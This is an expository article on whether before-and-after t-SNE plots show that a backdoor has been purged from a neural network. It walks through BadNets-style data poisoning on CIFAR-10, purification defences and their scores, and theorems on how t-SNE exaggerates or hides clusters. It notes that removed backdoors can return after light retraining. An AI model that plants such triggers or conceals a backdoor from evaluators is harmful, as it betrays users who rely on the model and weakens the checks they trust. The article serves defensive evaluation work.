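# t-SNE plots as evidence that a backdoor has been removed from a neural network

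## Backdoors, purification and hidden-layer features

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to remove backdoors, a repair usually called purification. Papers on purification report how well the repaired network classifies images, and they often include t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps of the network's internal activity, from before and after the repair. When inputs with the trigger form a separate cluster in the first plot and mix with the other inputs in the second, authors tend to take the change as a sign that the backdoor is gone. Whether the plots justify that conclusion depends on what a backdoor does inside a network and on how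 much the classification scores leave unmeasured.

### A patch that means "aeroplane"

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described two ways a user can end up with a backdoored network. The user may pay an outside firm to train a network, or may download a trained one and adapt it to a new task. Either way, the user can test the network on held-out images, but a backdoored network still scores well because none of those images contains the trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on a road sign. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

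The same attack works on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and ships. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images in each class.

The attacker first chooses a trigger. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), it is a 3 × 3 patch at a fixed place, covering nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. In *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026), it is a 4 × 4 pattern in the bottom-right corner. The attacker then chooses a target class, such as class 0 (aeroplanes), to which the network should assign every image with the trigger. Next, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images, whatever they depict, and labels them all as aeroplanes. Each altered image is a poisoned sample. At a poisoning rate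 of 10%, which is common in experiments, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned. During training, the network learns the ten classes from the other 45,000 images, and from the poisoned samples it learns to associate the trigger with the aeroplane class.

After training, the attacker can add the patch to any new image. A test image with the patch is called a triggered sample. For example, the network labels a patched photograph of a frog as an aeroplane.

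Two percentages describe how well this has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. The ASR excludes aeroplanes because the network should label them "aeroplane" even without a backdoor. That leaves 9,000 of the 10,000 test images, so an ASR of 2% means that 180 triggered images still go to the target class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned samples and a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network. Clean accuracy was 90.00% and the ASR was 99.70%, which would be 8,973 of 9,000 triggered images.

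A network with no backdoor can still have an ASR above zero, because it misclassifies some images as the target class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% for one such network on CIFAR-10. If the target class were aeroplanes and the network's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 0.7% of the other images as aeroplanes, or some 64 in 9,000. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured ASRs of 0.6% to 4.5% on networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, but it accepted a network as clean only if its ASR stayed below 5%, which caps the range. An ASR of 2% may therefore be only ordinary error.

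A low ASR can also make a repair look better than it is. If the network labels a triggered image of a frog as a deer rather than as the attacker's target class, the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered samples that the network assigns to their true class. Across their experiments, the defences recovered true classes best on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and worst on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

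### How purification works

Most purification methods start from the backdoored network and a small set of clean images with correct labels. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues training on the clean images to try to remove the rule about the patch. Results vary a lot with the set-up. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BadNets networks in BackdoorBench's own pipeline, with 10% poisoning, the average ASR fell to 1.5%. In their second set-up, with a slightly different network and 5% poisoning, it was still 37% after fine-tuning.

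One possible explanation comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning at the same two poisoning rates on a different attack. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so further training had little to correct and may have barely changed the weights. At 10%, the network classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its internal activity much more.

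Pruning methods look for the neurons that carry the backdoor and switch them off. ANP prunes neurons that react strongly to small adversarial disturbances. CLP, which needs no images, removes channels whose weights allow a small change in the input to produce a large change in the output.

A third family tries to reconstruct the trigger. The defender searches for a pattern that sends images of every kind to one class, then trains the network on images that carry the pattern and their correct labels, so that it unlearns the connection. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF work this way. Adversarial unlearning skips the search for a single trigger. At each step it looks for a small change to each clean image that makes the network err, then adjusts the weights so that the changed image gets its correct label after all. In symbols, the defender picks the weights θ that minimise the worst loss any permitted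 change δ can cause:

min over θ of [ max over δ of loss( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where f is the network, x the image and y its true class. In a backdoored network a change that resembles the trigger is an easy way to cause an error, so the search should often find one. I-BAU and SAU belong to this family. Much the same approaches exist for language models, where *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) lists trigger reconstruction, pruning and unlearning among the defences.

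Zhu and colleagues applied ten defences to their BadNets network. The table shows six of them, and its last column is calculated for 9,000 triggered images.

| Defence | Family | Clean accuracy | ASR | Images still sent to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.00% | 99.70% | 8,973 |
| Neural Cleanse | Trigger reconstruction | 89.70% | 1.40% | 126 |
| BTI-DBF | Trigger reconstruction | 88.94% | 1.60% | 144 |
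| ANP | Pruning | 85.71% | 0.20% | 18 |
| CLP | Pruning | 77.28% | 6.14% | 553 |
| I-BAU | Adversarial unlearning | 89.86% | 1.50% | 135 |
| SAU | Adversarial unlearning | 84.83% | 2.40% | 216 |

Nearly all of these results are successes by the usual scores, though CLP lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points. However, BadNets is an easy attack to defend against. Against SIG, which leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct, the ASR was still 99.57% after Neural Cleanse and 93.62% after I-BAU.

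### Inside the network

Clean accuracy and ASR depend only on the class the network predicts. To reach that prediction, the network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A CIFAR-10 image enters a ResNet-18 as 3,072 numbers (1,024 pixels in three colours) and reaches the last layer, the classifier, as 512. Those 512 numbers are the image's hidden-layer features. Other layers have features too, but papers on backdoors usually use the ones that enter the classifier.

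The final classifier is simple. For each class *k* it holds 512 weights, **w**ₖ, and one constant, bₖ. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight, adds up the products and then adds the constant:

score of class *k* = **w**ₖ · **z** + bₖ

where **z** stands for the features. The class with the highest score wins. Everything that distinguishes a frog from an aeroplane must therefore be present in **z** already, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

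The trigger has to affect the prediction through the same sum. Suppose adding the patch to an image moves its features from **z** to **z** + **d**. The score of the target class *t* then increases relative to that of any other class *k* by (**w**ₜ − **w**ₖ) · **d**. The backdoor works on that image if these increases give the target class the highest of the ten scores.

Gu and colleagues observed some of this shift directly. In a road-sign network with a backdoor, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They then kept the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones on Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded the network might. The same neurons were still active when the trigger was present, and accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs but 61.6% on triggered ones.

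A purified network with a low ASR may still have the shift. The defence may have shrunk **d** to almost nothing, but it only needs to make (**w**ₜ − **w**ₖ) · **d** small, which it can also do by changing the direction of **d** or the weights of the final classifier. Ten classes have only nine independent differences between their scores, so at least 503 of the 512 feature dimensions have no effect on which class scores highest. The patch could shift the features along those dimensions as strongly as it did before purification, even with an ASR of 1%.

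Hidden-layer features can have 512 dimensions, too many to view directly, so t-SNE places each image on a plane where images with similar features tend to end up close together. In backdoored networks, images with the trigger often form a separate cluster on this map. The pattern is so common that *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the assumption that it will appear a name, latent separability, and then presents attacks that break it. Wu and colleagues include t-SNE among the 18 analysis tools in their benchmark to help observe "whether the backdoor is formed or not".

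### Three models, and who has them

Judging a repair properly involves comparing three networks. The backdoored model is the network as the attacker left it. The purified model is the same network after a defence has been applied. The clean reference model has the same design and task, but its training data contained no poisoned samples. It is the standard for the other two because it gives an idea of how features respond to the patch in a network that was not trained to react to it.

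Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) developed *PBP*, a defence for networks that detect malware. They identified the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and compared those neurons' activity on malware with and without the trigger. The trigger made little difference in the clean model, but in the backdoored model it shifted the activity substantially, and the shift grew from layer to layer. They aimed to remove this shift through purification.

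Researchers can make this comparison because they planted the backdoor themselves. They know the trigger and the target class, have the poisoned training set, and can train a clean reference model. A practitioner who has downloaded a suspicious network has far less information. Zhu and colleagues, like most of the literature, assume that the defender has only the network and a few clean images. They set this at 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, which is too few to train a new network from scratch. The practitioner can use these images to estimate clean accuracy before and after the repair. But without the trigger, they cannot create triggered samples, so they cannot measure the ASR or map where triggered samples fall.

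The clean reference model is the hardest of the three to obtain. The closest match is what Xu and colleagues call a never-poisoned twin, a network trained by repeating the original run with each poisoned sample replaced by its unaltered original. Building one requires knowing which samples the attacker altered. An independently trained clean network of the same design can be used instead, though random variation between training runs will introduce some differences. Even researchers, who need only extra computing to train a twin, often don't use one. None of the six evaluation protocols that Xu and colleagues audited includes one.

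The omission matters because a defence changes any network it is applied to, backdoored or not. Xu and colleagues applied eight defences from BackdoorBench to clean twins, which had no backdoor. Seven lowered the twins' accuracy, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU, and the eighth ruined most of the twins. A difference in accuracy or features between a backdoored model and its purified version therefore combines the defence's effect on the backdoor with the effect it would have had on any network.

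The clean reference model can also be used to define removal. Zhu and colleagues consider unlearning complete when the purified model's outputs match the clean model's on both ordinary and poisoned inputs. An ASR of 1% doesn't establish this, because it shows only that one patch, which the researcher already knew, rarely makes the model assign images to one particular class. The features may still shift when the patch appears, and a somewhat different pattern may still activate the backdoor. In several experiments, a little retraining on a handful of poisoned samples restored a backdoor that had supposedly been removed.

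## How t-SNE works and what is proved about its plots

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced it as an improvement on SNE, an earlier method that tended to crowd points together in the middle of the map. The algorithm uses only the distances between points, which here are the hidden-layer features of the images. Whoever draws the plot then adds colours to show the class labels and which images carry the trigger, information the algorithm does not use.

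### Neighbour probabilities

The first step turns distances into probabilities. For each point *i*, t-SNE computes how likely *i* would be to pick each other point *j* as its neighbour, if the chance of a pick fell with distance along a bell curve centred on *i*:

p(j|i) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₗ exp(−Dᵢₗ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the features of images *i* and *j*, σᵢ is the width of the bell curve, and the sum runs over every point except *i*. The probabilities for each *i* add up to 1.

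Suppose three other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from *i*, and 2σᵢ² = 4. The squared distances are 1, 4 and 9, so the three exponentials are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.105, which add up to 1.252. Dividing each by the total gives neighbour probabilities of about 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08.

The user sets σᵢ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The program then searches for the σᵢ that produces that perplexity. The perplexity of point *i* is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of its neighbour probabilities. A point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30. In the example, the perplexity is about 2.4, out of a possible 3, because the third point receives little of the probability.

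Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended perplexity values between 5 and 50, used 40 themselves, and found the method fairly robust to the choice. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue that perplexity should be about the size of the expected clusters. For the CIFAR-10 test set, that would be 1,000.

Because the perplexity is the same for every point, σᵢ is small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. An isolated point still gets as many neighbours as any other, because the program widens its bell curve until it covers enough distant points. This step already discards some information about how far apart the points are.

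The probabilities are also lopsided: an isolated point may rely heavily on a point that barely registers it in return. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points *n*:

pᵢⱼ = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2n

This gives each point a total of at least 1/(2n), however remote it is. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because without it, an outlier's position would have almost no effect on the result, so the algorithm could put it almost anywhere.

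### Arranging the points on the plane

t-SNE now needs a matching set of similarities for the positions on the plane. Using the same bell curve there causes trouble, because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four. Points at a moderate distance from *i* in the feature space have nowhere to go on the plane except much too far out. Under the old method, each of them then pulled weakly on *i*, and together these pulls crushed the map into its centre and closed the gaps between groups.

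The remedy was a curve with a heavier tail, a Student t-distribution, which is the "t" in the name. If **m**ᵢ is the position of point *i* on the plane, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖**m**ᵢ − **m**ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all pairs, so that the similarities add up to 1. The change has a large effect on distances. Before division by the total, the bell curve exp(−r²) falls to 0.1 at a distance of about 1.5 and to 0.01 at about 2.1. The heavy-tailed curve reaches 0.1 at a distance of 3 and 0.01 only at about 10. Two groups that are moderately dissimilar can therefore end up far apart on the plane. The white space between clusters comes partly from the data and partly from this choice of curve.

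A good map is one where the qᵢⱼ match the pᵢⱼ. t-SNE measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ )

The loss penalises drawing close neighbours far apart more than drawing distant points close together. A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the loss. A pair of distant points drawn close together, with the two values swapped, adds nothing itself and does harm only by leaving less similarity for other pairs. The method therefore gives priority to keeping near neighbours together.

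To reduce the loss, the program starts with all points in a tiny random cloud and moves them step by step. This is gradient descent, and the gradient for point *i* is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) (**m**ᵢ − **m**ⱼ) / (1 + ‖**m**ᵢ − **m**ⱼ‖²)

Each pair of points acts like a spring, pulling the two together if they are more similar in the features than on the plane and pushing them apart otherwise. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50, which is called early exaggeration. The extra pull contracts groups into tight clusters with empty space around them, so whole groups can move past one another while the overall layout forms. A widely used later implementation multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps.

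The loss has many local minima, so different random starts can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the maps varied little from run to run. Modern implementations often start from an informative layout instead of a random one.

Their results explain why the method spread. On 6,000 handwritten digits, it separated the ten digits almost perfectly, while three older techniques left large overlaps. They also tested a variant that used 60,000 digits to compute the neighbour probabilities. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% using only the variant's two map coordinates and 5.75% using all 784 pixels. However, clusters did not always match the labels. In a set of 400 face photographs, some people's ten pictures split into two clusters, usually because of a turned head, a very different expression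 or glasses.

### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is an older and simpler way to draw such a plot. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and plots each point's position along the two. These positions are weighted sums of the features, with the same weights for every point. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap between two groups on a PCA plot is at least as wide in the features. However, the plot leaves out all variation in the remaining directions. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the first two directions captured 49% of the variance in a set of mouse brain cells but under 7% in a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. If a trigger shifted the features along a direction with little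 overall variance, the shift could be invisible on a PCA plot. t-SNE is more likely to show the shifted points as a group, but its plots have no fixed scale, and it may stretch one region while compressing another. When de Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved local neighbourhoods best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a distance-preserving method, preserved the overall layout best.

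Papers also use UMAP, a method closely related to t-SNE. Both methods balance attraction between neighbours against repulsion between all points. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters look tighter and more distinct. UMAP shares most of the weaknesses described below, though some are sometimes milder.

### When clusters in the data appear on the plot

Two theoretical papers support the use of t-SNE for finding clusters. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analysed the early exaggeration phase. They assumed that the data were already clustered, meaning that any two points in the same cluster have a similarity pᵢⱼ above a certain minimum. They proved that each cluster shrinks exponentially on the plane, down to a size that depends on how similar its points are to those in other clusters. The result holds when the exaggeration factor times the step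 size is about a tenth of the number of points. The standard settings, a factor of 12 and a step size of 200, satisfy their conditions for plots of up to roughly 20,000 points, which would include the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Even if each cluster shrinks, two could shrink onto the same spot, so a reader also needs to know that they end up apart. Linderman and Steinerberger argued that a random start makes such an overlap extremely unlikely, but they did not prove it. Arora and colleagues proved it under stricter conditions. They showed that the centres of the clusters barely move during the early steps while the clusters contract around them. Since random starting positions put the centres a little apart, the clusters end up apart too. With high probability, any two points in a cluster are then at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

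Their conditions apply to the data in the original space:

- Within a cluster, distances must be nearly equal. For some value *b*, no squared distance may be smaller than b/(1 + γ), and each point must have at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of *b*.
- Between clusters, every squared distance must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of *b*.
- No cluster may be smaller than a tenth of the average size.

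A larger γ allows points within a cluster to be closer together but requires clusters to be farther apart. For 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, squared distances must be at least 0.91*b* within a cluster and 1.9*b* between clusters. With γ = 1, these minimums change to 0.5*b* and about 10*b*. Because of the size condition, the guarantee would not cover a group of fewer than 91 triggered samples in a plot of 10,000 images that form ten classes and one triggered group.

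The theorem also requires far stronger exaggeration than people use in practice. For *n* points in *k* clusters, the factor must be well above k²√n log n and well below *n*. With ten clusters and 10,000 points, the first limit is about 92,000 and the second is 10,000, so no factor satisfies both. With ten clusters, a factor can fall between the limits only if there are more than about two million points. The analysis covers t-SNE only up to the end of the exaggeration phase, but real runs continue for hundreds of steps after it. The theorem explains why t-SNE tends to find clusters, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plot of CIFAR-10 features is accurate.

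Even without these restrictions, the guarantee would establish only that well-separated clusters in the features appear as clusters in the plot. A reader has to infer the features from the plot. A plot with a separate cluster of triggered samples could come from features where those samples are barely separate, unless something else rules that out. The guarantee would help more with a plot where the triggered samples have merged with the rest, because well-separated features could not have produced it. But that would exclude only separation strong enough to meet the theorem's conditions, and only in plots made with the theorem's settings.

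### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the step from picture to features fails, and by how much. Their main measure of separation is the silhouette score. For a point *i* whose group is known,

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the average distance from *i* to the other members of its own group, and *b* is the average distance from *i* to the members of the nearest other group. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, the score is 0.75. If *a* is 8 and *b* is 8.1, it is about 0.01. The score of a whole dataset is the average over its points. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, close to 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when points tend to be nearer to another group than to their own. A researcher can compute it from the original features or from the positions on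 the plot, and the two results can differ enormously.

The reason is a property of the neighbour probabilities. Add the same constant C to every squared distance. Each exponential then becomes

exp(−(D² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The first factor on the right does not depend on the neighbour *j*. It appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities do not change. Their perplexity does not change either, so the program's search finds the same σ. Everything t-SNE does afterwards depends on the features only through these probabilities, so the possible plots are the same.

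In the earlier example, the squared distances 1, 4 and 9 gave probabilities of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101, 104 and 109. With 2σ² = 4, every exponential shrinks by the same factor, e⁻²⁵, so the probabilities don't change. But the farthest point, which was three times as far away as the nearest, is now only 1.04 times as far.

Multiplying all distances by a constant changes nothing either, because σ scales in proportion. Combining the two operations can bring any dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. The last row of the table adds 1,000 to each squared distance and then divides the result by 1,000.

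| Squared distances | 2σ² | Neighbour probabilities | Farthest distance ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 4 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.08 | 3 |
| 101, 104, 109 | 4 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.08 | 1.04 |
| 1.001, 1.004, 1.009 | 0.004 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.08 | 1.004 |

The perplexity setting can make t-SNE exaggerate tiny differences in distance. It requires each point to have a few strongly weighted neighbours, so the algorithm shrinks σ, the width of the Gaussian around each point, until those differences determine which points are the neighbours.

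Points with the enlarged distances can be built by giving every point an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. The squared distance between any two points then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. The original coordinates don't change, so the groups are as far apart as before in absolute terms. But each point now also differs from every other in a way unrelated to its group, and these differences make the separation between groups small by comparison.

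The gap between triggered samples and the rest on a backdoored network's t-SNE plot therefore can't measure **d**, the shift in the features that the trigger causes. Shrinking all distances, including **d**, a thousandfold leaves the plot unchanged, and so does adding a constant that makes **d** small compared with the ordinary differences between images.

### The same plot from different data, and the reverse

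Bergam and colleagues derived their main theorem from this property. For any dataset that divides into groups, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots from both, whatever the perplexity. They call the second dataset an impostor. They proved similar results for two other common measures of cluster strength, so the problem isn't specific to the silhouette score.

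A corollary covers the most extreme case, in which half of the points sit at one location and the other half at a second location. t-SNE can plot this dataset as two dots with zero loss, and the plot has a silhouette score of 1, the highest possible. Adding constants to the squared distances produces datasets whose scores take every value between 0 and 1, and the two dots are an optimal t-SNE plot for each of them. Even a plot with perfect clusters therefore gives no information about how strong the clusters in the data are.

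Adding a constant does not change the order of distances, so each point in an impostor dataset has the same nearest neighbours in the same order. If triggered samples form their own cluster on a faithful plot, their closest neighbours in the features are probably other triggered samples. The plot does not show whether those neighbours are closer than other samples by a factor of three or by less than 1%.

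Bergam and colleagues found something similar with ordinary data, using points drawn from a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances between points became more alike, but the plots stayed qualitatively the same. The positive theory also predicts this. For such clouds in *d* dimensions, Arora and colleagues' proof requires the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors, while the radius of each cloud grows like d^(1/2). In high dimensions, t-SNE can therefore separate clouds whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide. This makes it sensitive to the presence of groups but a poor measure of how far apart they are.

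A further theorem shows that, conversely, nearly identical data can give completely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from *n* points, and any tolerance, say 1%, there are two datasets whose corresponding squared pairwise distances agree to within that tolerance, where one dataset can produce the first plot and the other can produce the second. The proof moves the data behind both plots towards the regular simplex, where the two datasets become almost indistinguishable.

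The last row of the table above shows how this works for a single point, with neighbours at squared distances of 1.001, 1.004 and 1.009. Swapping the first and last distances changes each by less than 1%, but it lowers the first neighbour's probability from 0.62 to 0.08 and raises the third's from 0.08 to 0.62. In the paper's demonstration with 200 points that were all about equally far apart, changing the distances by no more than about 1% produced strikingly different plots.

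### Clusters and outliers that the plot hides

Those results mostly concern plots that show too much structure. A claim that a backdoor is gone usually relies on a plot where a cluster has vanished, so the risk of a plot showing too little structure matters at least as much.

Bergam and colleagues proved that adding one point can completely hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. They compared two datasets of n points. In the first, all squared distances are 1 and the silhouette score is 0. The second has two groups, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups, and a score of about 0.42. They then added a point at the average position of each dataset. In the two-group dataset, the squared distance from this central point to every other point is 1 − 1/(2n), just under 1, so it is the nearest neighbour of every other point. The same is true in the dataset without groups. At a perplexity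 of 1, all of a point's neighbour probability goes to its nearest neighbour, so both datasets have the same neighbour probabilities and the same possible plots.

A perplexity of 1 is far below the usual range, and the pull of the central point weakens as the perplexity rises. But a single point at the centre also destroyed the clusters at typical settings in the paper's experiments, which used 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The added points in these examples are adversarial, and there is no evidence that a purification method produces them by accident.

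In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found another way that t-SNE can lose structure. They studied the map with the lowest possible loss. If all points are equally far apart, or if the perplexity is at least n − 1, this map puts every point in the same place. With a fixed σ, the lowest-loss map of random points on a high-dimensional sphere squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny disc, and most points have a close neighbour on the map that was not close in the data.

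This result seems to conflict with the positive guarantees. Li and Mossel examined a sphere with a thin band around its equator removed, which leaves two caps. The theorem of Arora and colleagues suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps, while the new result implies that the best map collapses. Both can be true if the map is tiny but shows two separate caps when enlarged, and the numerical examples mainly support this explanation. Alternatively, the clusters might form during early exaggeration and break up in later steps, or gradient descent might stop at a local minimum that happens to look better than the best map. In the experiments, the map at the end of early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one. The guarantees cover only the earlier map, so they cannot simply be applied to a finished plot.

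A t-SNE plot can also hide how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measured this by the width of the widest empty strip separating the outlier from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). This ratio has no upper limit in the features, but on a t-SNE plot with many points it can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. The bound holds for every stationary map, meaning one where the forces on all points balance and gradient descent can come to rest.

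The limit comes from the averaging step, which gives outliers a definite position by ensuring that each point has a total similarity of at least 1/(2n). If an outlier moved very far out, its total similarity on the plane would fall towards zero, and the mismatch would pull it back in. An image whose features lie a thousand diameters from all others would appear at most a few diameters away, and ratios above 0.2 were rare in the paper's experiments. The theorem covers one outlying point at a time, but in the experiments on fraud and news data, whole groups of outliers blended into the other clusters.

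### Limits of any two-dimensional plot

Switching to another plotting method would not solve every problem. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions any method needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. They represented the data as a graph that records which pairs of points are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if, for some distance *r*, every pair of neighbours is less than *r* apart and every other pair is at least *r* apart.

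For all but a vanishing fraction of the possible graphs on *n* points, a Euclidean map needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. Most of these graphs are unlike real data, because about half of all pairs in them are neighbours. The required dimension is much lower when each point has only a few neighbours, but it still grows roughly as log n / log log n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number. When the paper allows some overlap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours, and considers spaces more general than Euclidean ones, typical graphs need about log n dimensions. The problem often remains even when the data has pronounced clusters.

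This result is compatible with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, because it concerns individual neighbours and theirs concerns whole clusters. A plot may show ten classes correctly and still place many images next to the wrong neighbours. When a plot is used to judge a repair, the risk of being misled is greatest if the argument depends on fine detail, such as a handful of triggered samples that lie next to images of their true class. The impossibility result casts less doubt on the broad observation that triggered samples form one large group.

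### Do the theorems apply to real networks?

Bergam and colleagues prove that misleading datasets exist. They don't show that the features of backdoored or purified networks are such datasets, and there is a reason to doubt that these features are exact impostors. Adding a constant to all squared distances between *n* points produces a set that spans *n* − 1 dimensions, because each point after the first adds a dimension. The features of a ResNet-18 have 512 dimensions, so a plot of more than 513 images can't come from an exact impostor of this kind.

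Independent random variation spread evenly over 512 features adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, with a typical deviation of about 6%. Bergam and colleagues point out that ignoring such a constant can be useful, since it may filter out noise that would otherwise hide real groups. Removing the noise may help someone who wants to know whether triggered samples still differ systematically from the rest, but it will mislead someone who wants to know how large the difference is compared with normal variation.

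Many people reduce their data with PCA before they run t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton, for example, reduced theirs to 30 dimensions. This breaks the exact invariance, because PCA may discard part of the variation that the added constant represents, but it does not make the plots trustworthy. In tests on 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores. The extra-coordinate construction suggests a reason. Each added coordinate has very little variance, so PCA tends to drop it and keep the directions that separate the groups. t-SNE then shows strong clusters, although the clusters in the full features are weak.

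A researcher who has a network's features and knows which images carry the trigger can check the plot directly by computing the silhouette score in all 512 dimensions and reporting it beside the plot. A high score on the plot but a low one in the features would mean that the plot exaggerates a cluster, and the reverse would mean that it hides one.

De Bodt and colleagues, several of whom develop methods for making two-dimensional plots, defend these plots against critics who want to abandon them. In their view, the plots help people notice things they weren't looking for, such as mislabelled data or unexpected groups, and let readers inspect a dataset they would never download. But they treat what a plot suggests as a hypothesis that needs a separate test. By that standard, a t-SNE plot of a purified network is a reason to measure, by another method, whether the trigger still shifts the features.

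## Before-and-after plots in purification papers

In most published plots of successful repairs, the triggered images leave their own cluster and join the other images. Feature shift tuning instead gathers the triggered images into a separate cluster, and its attack success rate is also very low.

### Triggered images that rejoin the rest

Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, built a defence on the idea that the cluster formed by poisoned samples is the backdoor. They attacked small image networks on CIFAR-10 in five ways and plotted the features that enter the final classifier. Each plot contains all the poisoned training samples and a random 20% of the clean ones, which at a poisoning rate of 10% would be about 5,000 poisoned and 9,000 clean points. The poisoned samples formed their own cluster in all five plots. For the three attacks that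 change labels, this cluster had ten parts, one for each original class, so the features still reflected what the images depicted.

Their method, MCLDef, first reconstructs the trigger and adds it to clean images. It then retrains the network to move the features of these images. For one triggered image, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(**z**, **z**₀)/τ) / ( exp(s(**z**, **z**₀)/τ) + exp(s(**z**, **z**₁)/τ) ) ]

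where **z** stands for the image's features in the network under repair, **z**₀ for the backdoored network's features of the same image without the trigger, and **z**₁ for the backdoored network's features with it. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and τ is 0.5. If **z** still points along **z**₁ and at right angles to **z**₀, the loss is 2.13. If the two are swapped, it drops to 0.13.

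Against BadNets, the cluster broke up after MCLDef, but also after Neural Cleanse and after NAD, a form of fine-tuning guided by a second, already fine-tuned copy of the network. Yue and colleagues saw fewer stray triggered points after MCLDef, which they took as a sign of better clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was less than one point higher after MCLDef, at 82.19% against 81.37% for Neural Cleanse and 81.71% for NAD, and the position of triggered images has no direct bearing on accuracy on clean ones. The ASR fell from 99.64% to 2.22% after MCLDef, 3.58% after Neural Cleanse and 5.76% after NAD.

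The MCLDef plot is also weak as independent evidence, because the loss trains the network to move features in the way the plot shows. The plot does test whether training on a reconstructed trigger also works on the real one.

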